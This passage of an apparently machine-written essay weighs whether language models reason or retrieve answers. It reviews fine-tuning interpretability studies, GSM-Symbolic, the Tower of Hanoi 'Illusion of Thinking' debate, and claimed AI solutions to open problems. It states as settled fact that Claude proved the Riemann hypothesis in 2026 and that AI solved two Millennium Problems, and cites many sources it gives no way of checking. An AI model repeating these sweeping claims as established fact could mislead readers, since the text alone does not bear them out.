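An invalid trace doesn't mean that the model retrieved the answer. The small maze model with swapped traces solved 83.3% of new mazes, and there are far too many possible mazes for it to have stored their routes. It must have worked out each route from the maze itself, even though its trace described a different maze. Its failure on most caves shows that its method was narrow, but it was still working out routes rather than recalling them. People, too, can often do something correctly and explain it badly. Puduppully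 and colleagues write that an invalid trace "does not show that no useful reasoning occurred internally".

A valid trace is equally inconclusive, because a model that has memorised a textbook proof can reproduce every step correctly and pass the checker.

### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

If a model's reasoning text can't show how it finds its answers, changes inside the network might. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied toy models whose abilities they had chosen. In one experiment, they pretrained a small network on several tasks, including counting how often a particular letter, nearly always *a*, occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned the network to count *b*, using strings that often or always had exactly one more *b* than *a*.

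The fine-tuned network did well only on strings with that pattern. It had kept its method for counting *a* and learned to adjust the result, an adjustment the researchers call a wrapper. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count *a*. When *b* had been common in pretraining, the network learned to count *b* properly, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern.

The team also took models that wrote children's stories and fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists. One such model put twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a model whose pretraining had contained none. After both were trained for 30 steps on stories with twists, the first model included them in 56% of its stories and the second in 31%. The first model had evidently kept some of what it had learned about twists, even though it rarely wrote them before this training.

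These experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning can hide or redirect an ability without removing it. They are weaker evidence on whether fine-tuning can build a new one, because most of them tested whether an old ability had survived. The wrapper in the counting task builds on an ability from pretraining, but it is also the kind of shortcut Kambhampati suspects. A finding that fine-tuning changed little inside the network can therefore support both the elicitation view and the sceptics' view.

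### Stronger use of an existing circuit

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a larger model, Llama-7B, on a task that requires keeping track of objects in boxes. For example, after reading that the apple is in box F and the computer is in box Q, the model must complete "Box F contains the". Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic but not on boxes were right 82% of the time.

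Attention heads are the parts of the network that move information between words. The researchers found a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B that matched the whole model's accuracy when they disabled the other heads. The same 72 heads scored 73% and 72% in the two fine-tuned models, or 88–89% of those models' full accuracy, and still passed along the position of the right box. Copying the heads' activity from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B made it better at the task.

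The 88% figure overstates the original circuit's contribution to the improvement. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 16 points, but the circuit's 72 heads alone account for only 6 or 7 of those points. When the researchers searched the fine-tuned models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original 72. Fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism and also brought many more heads into the task. Whether this counts as elicitation depends on what the extra heads did before fine-tuning and how much an ability can grow before we call it new.

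### Before and during reasoning

Neither of these studies used models that write long traces. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, compared seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B, from the base model to versions trained by distillation or reinforcement learning. They trained probes to predict the right answer from the model's internal activity, first just after it had read the question and then at later points in the trace.

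The base model's activity already contained some information about the answer. On true-or-false versions of competition mathematics problems, a probe of this activity was right 64.9% of the time, compared with 53.7% for a probe of an untrained network. Post-training usually raised the probe's accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, even where it raised the accuracy of written answers by 20 or 30. Most of the improvement in written answers therefore came while the model was writing its reasoning trace. On hard problems, the network's state before the trace was almost useless for predicting whether the model would answer correctly, but its state afterwards was much more informative.

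The researchers also replaced one post-trained model's own trace with various other texts. Rows of dots, repetitions of the question and traces from unrelated problems didn't improve the probe's accuracy, but relevant traces from a stronger model did, and they helped the base model too. The result with swapped traces in small maze models was the opposite, probably because the models were trained differently. A model trained only on irrelevant traces learns to work without their content, whereas a model pretrained on ordinary text has learned to use the content of what it is given.

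A trace often states its conclusion before the end, so a probe could partly be detecting an answer that is already in the text. The experiment shows that the meaning of a trace affects the network, but doesn't prove that every step does.

### Newer evidence from inside the network

Several other studies find that reinforcement learning reuses abilities the model already has. *Select and Improve*, which focuses on mathematics, reports that reinforcement learning produced no new reasoning patterns and only improved how the model selects and combines patterns from earlier training. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) left the network unchanged and trained a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the activity at one layer. For many choices of layer, this recovered a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning. A single vector can hold very little mathematical knowledge,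 so that knowledge must have come from the unchanged network.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that a vector taken from a base model's activity made the reasoning model backtrack nearly as well as a vector taken from the reasoning model itself. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model already had the signal but did not use it to backtrack, so fine-tuning had to connect the signal to the behaviour. This is hard to classify as either pure elicitation or a wholly new skill.

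*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tries to separate existing abilities from newly learned ones by building a hybrid model. The base model writes the text, and a classifier taken from the reasoning model determines when to add a vector for a particular kind of reasoning step. But the vectors come from training the base model to predict the reasoning model's next tokens, so they may add new information as well as activate existing abilities.

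*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tracked small models through reinforcement learning on Tic-Tac-Toe and concluded that training "neither adds nor removes concept information" but changes which features dominate in the middle layers. It tested for only seven concepts, and only at the last token of the prompt. If the model works out its move while writing the trace, as the probe results suggest for harder problems, this method would miss that computation.

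What researchers find may depend as much on how long the model was trained as on where they look. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* tracked a fixed set of internal features and found that about 86% of their total amplification happened in the first 50 steps and mostly involved formatting. Training for another 2,000 steps from an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when grading ignored format. Researchers who stopped at the plateau would have found that the model had learned little more than how to present its answers.

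## What altered puzzles and newly solved problems show

Much of the public argument about whether language models reason goes back to two papers from Apple. Both tested finished models instead of comparing them before and after fine-tuning. One altered school mathematics problems and the other made puzzles steadily larger, and both presented the resulting errors as evidence against general reasoning. Since then, models have solved problems that nobody had solved before.

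### New numbers in old problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same steps. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than on a typical set of new versions, though the drop was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers suspect contamination and hypothesise that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

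They also found it striking that scores varied so much between sets of 100 new problems, by over 12 points for one model and about 15 for another. But chance alone could produce this much variation. If a model had an independent 80% chance of solving each problem, its best and worst scores across 50 such sets would typically differ by about 18 points. The variation is evidence that the models were unreliable, but not that they were matching patterns.

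In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. Only eight showed a significant change. The new problems also contained somewhat larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to match them, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. All 25 models faced the same 100 originals, so if those were slightly easier, 21 of the models could do better on them without contamination. However, a drop that isn't significant could still be real, and a comparison with only 100 originals will miss small drops.

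Another experiment in *GSM-Symbolic* is harder to dismiss. The researchers added a remark to each problem that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Scores fell for every model, by over 65% in the worst case. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark usually didn't help.

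In school exercises nearly every number matters, so a model trained on them could learn to use every number it sees, which is the kind of shortcut Kambhampati describes. But the models got the rest of the kiwi calculation right, so they were carrying out a procedure on a problem they had misread. Długosz and colleagues left these problems out of their retest, and the original results are for models from 2024 or earlier.

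### Puzzles that grow until the model fails

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems whose difficulty they could control. They used Blocksworld and three other puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs, the shortest solution has $2^n - 1$ moves.
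- **Checker Jumping:** swap two rows of $n$ checkers by sliding and jumping, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- **River Crossing:** take $n$ actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is present.

The models included DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the tests used 25 samples at each puzzle size. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models led at medium sizes, and beyond some size every model failed almost completely. In Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight discs. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote shorter reasoning traces, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the solution algorithm for Hanoi or Checker Jumping made no meaningful difference.

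That last result complicates the paper's conclusion. A model that fails even when given the algorithm has trouble executing a long procedure, so its failure without the algorithm can't show that it lacked a correct method.

The River Crossing results are the best hint that the model was retrieving solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five-disc Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing examples are scarce on the web. But three pairs with a two-seat boat is the jealous husbands puzzle, which has circulated since the Middle Ages. Scarcity is therefore a poor explanation for this failure, unless changing the husbands and wives to agents and actors was enough to disguise the puzzle.

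### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Lawsen says Anthropic's Claude Opus mostly wrote. It made one plainly correct objection, that the River Crossing tests penalized models for failing to solve cases with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, which have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those cases. Their main result still holds, because most models had already failed at three pairs.

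Lawsen also argued that the models were running out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 discs but not 13. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before that, and suggests that models stop before they reach the limit. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some of the shorter traces, but it doesn't explain the wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that on eight-disc puzzles the first error typically came around move 40 of 255.

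Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves Hanoi with 15 discs. In a small number of trials, they nearly always succeeded. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because the recursive Hanoi program is in many textbooks and the models very likely retrieved it.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a better explanation of the collapse. They shuffled the disc labels, so that a memorised list of moves would be useless, and told the model which disc to move at every step. Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 still failed on long sequences. Raju and Netrapalli propose that small errors in the network's attention accumulate until one produces a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters: $r$, a noise rate, and $q$, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When $q = 2$, it reduces to

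$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)},$$

where $c$ is the length of the task. The table compares this formula, for an illustrative $r$ of 1 in 10,000, with a model that has a fixed 1% chance of error on each move.

| Discs | Moves | Accumulating errors (% solved) | Fixed 1% error per move (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 100 | 73 |
| 6 | 63 | 92 | 53 |
| 7 | 127 | 46 | 28 |
| 8 | 255 | 14 | 8 |
| 9 | 511 | 4 | 1 |

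Adding a few discs can therefore take accuracy from nearly perfect to nearly zero even if the model uses the same method throughout. The formula fitted most of the eight tasks that Raju and Netrapalli tried, but many curves with two adjustable parameters would fit a smooth decline, so the fit is only modest evidence for the mechanism. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It did fit when they made the model follow one fixed algorithm, which suggests that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

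### Do newer models still fail?

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong". He blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said that models "starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue". OpenAI makes these models, and the article gives no test results to support his claim. He added that it would be interesting to revisit Apple's experiments.

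The published retests used models older than GPT-5.5. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine puzzles and includes GPT-5 Pro, still describes a sharp collapse on long Hanoi solutions, but this doesn't contradict Bubeck's statement about GPT-5.5. Results from Blocksworld make his statement plausible, since some of Gemini 3 Pro's correct plans there had at least 200 actions, about the length at which Apple's models were failing at Hanoi.

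Even the newest models are less reliable than their best scores suggest. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) collected 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average was 86%.

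Independent errors could produce a gap like this even if the model doesn't depend on familiar wording. A model with an independent 97% chance on each of five tries would get all five right 86% of the time. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, reports consistent weaknesses of the same kind. A model that misreads a picture may reason well about what it thinks is there, so these errors are weak evidence about retrieval, though they do show that a model can be excellent at research mathematics and still fail at something a child can do.

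### Problems with no stored answer

A model can't recall a solution that nobody has written down. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the release consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, instead of a conventional paper.

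The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiles, that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof.

There were other successes. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post, djbinder ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

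The ranking matters because problems labeled "open" sometimes already have solutions that nobody has noticed. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website that tracks problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them went from "open" to "solved", but in some cases mathematicians had solved the problem years earlier. A model could answer such a problem by retrieval. An overlooked solution is far less likely for the most discussed problems in mathematics.

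Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, they asked specialists for 50 research calculations with unpublished answers that are hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web access and 46 without it, in one run each and with no hints. In several cases its answer differed from the specialist's, and the specialist turned out to be wrong. Some contributors had used AI tools on their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out leakage entirely. But leakage can't explain the cases where the model corrected the specialist, because a model repeating a leaked answer would have repeated the mistake.

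### How much was recombination?

These results rule out recall of whole solutions but not the assembly of known parts, which is mostly what the physics problems required. Chandra and colleagues describe them as "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a known technique extends a known result. They infer that Astra has memorised large parts of the literature, because it did nearly as well without web access.

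Models can find the right source and still fail because they don't adapt it to the problem. One problem was to find the Page time of a black string in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper solves the five-dimensional case. With web access, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM 5.3 used the paper's formulas without changing them for four dimensions, and got the wrong answer. Astra solved the problem. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 copied the starting data from a published paper although the question gave different data, a mistake it didn't make without web access. Astra's score means that it nearly always adapted its sources correctly.

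The Riemann proof also uses earlier work. Rubinstein is writing a guide to it for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, which is already 265 pages long. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates, proves the estimates from theorems in the literature, and lists the published results that the Lean code uses. The main inequality still rests on 13 assumptions that the guide doesn't prove outright, although the Lean code proves the whole theorem. Nobody can say how many of the proof's ideas are new until mathematicians have digested the argument.

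Even a proof built entirely from published techniques would have required working out which ones to combine. Mathematicians had those techniques too, and had been looking for a proof for over 160 years. Kambhampati's comparison with case-based planning still describes the process reasonably well, but it no longer gives much reason to expect limited results.

### A guesser with a sound checker

The best defence of the retrieval view is that the model only has to guess. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that a model can imitate steps it has seen on the way to "stitching together" a plausible result that can then be verified. Some successful systems do combine a model with a checker, as LLM-Modulo does. The article names Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which uses Lean as its checker. On this account, such systems succeed because the model makes a great many guesses, some of them right by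 luck, and the checker rejects the wrong ones.

The guesses would have to be much better than random. Suppose a proof needs 50 important choices, each with ten plausible options and only one that works. Random guessing would find the proof once in $10^{50}$ attempts on average. A checker that immediately rejected every wrong choice would cut this to at most 500 guesses, but Lean rejects only invalid steps, and a valid step may not bring the proof any closer to completion. The fine-tuned planners that wrote legal plans in new domains but never reached the goal would have passed that kind of check at every step.

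If the model instead made the right choice 90% of the time, about one attempt in 194 would succeed, and a checker could pick it out. So the reply can work, but only if the model usually chooses the right next step in a problem nobody has solved, which is a large part of what people mean by mathematical reasoning.

The reply also suggests that AI should do best where a lucky guess is easy to confirm, as with counterexamples. For example, one map that needed five colours would have refuted the four-colour theorem, whereas proving it took an argument about all maps. But djbinder found that, among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is only a rough test, since Lean makes proofs easy to confirm too.

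Results obtained without a proof checker are better evidence. Astra could run calculations on the physics problems, but it had no program to check whether its final answer was right, and each problem counted only once. When Quanta asked whether Lean had helped with the unit distance proof, Bubeck replied that people don't use Lean when they reason. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000, and that the model formalised its arguments afterwards. About $200 per problem is enough for a substantial search, but not nearly enough for blind trial and error.

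However, OpenAI chose which results to announce. In a reply to a reader, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that the company had also tried the model on problems it couldn't solve, including some of the Millennium Problems, a set with million-dollar prizes. The newsletter guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. Such a rate would matter for predicting whether a model will solve the next problem, but it wouldn't mean the successes were luck, because failing at 95 conjectures doesn't make a proof of the 96th any easier to guess. AI has since solved two of the Millennium Problems, the Riemann hypothesis and one about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids.

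A verifier can still help a model search, even if it can't do the searching. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), researchers made models unlearn a famous algorithm and then asked them to reinvent it. Without feedback from a verifier, the models' answers became shorter over successive rounds and contained fewer new ideas. One small model that had unlearned Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths considered always choosing the nearest unvisited point next, which is the method's central idea. It then objected that this was the same as Prim's algorithm, which solves a different problem. The model had found the missing idea through a related one but didn't recognise that it was useful.

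### People, search and training

The amount of human guidance varied widely between these results. Alpöge, an expert in the field, guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Mowshowitz in a later post). The finished code doesn't show how much his early choices narrowed the search, so the proof is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than the physics calculations are, even though it is a far greater achievement. Chandra and colleagues also mention open problems that agents solved for people with no formal mathematical expertise, who are unlikely to have guided the agents to the answer.

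Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the autonomous results an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics, but an existence proof doesn't show which part of the system was responsible. The physics results suggest that stored knowledge was essential, and most of that knowledge probably came from pretraining. The skill of adapting it could have come from either pretraining or RLVR. As with the disguised planning tasks, finding out which would require having the base model attempt the problems many times, and OpenAI hasn't released that model.
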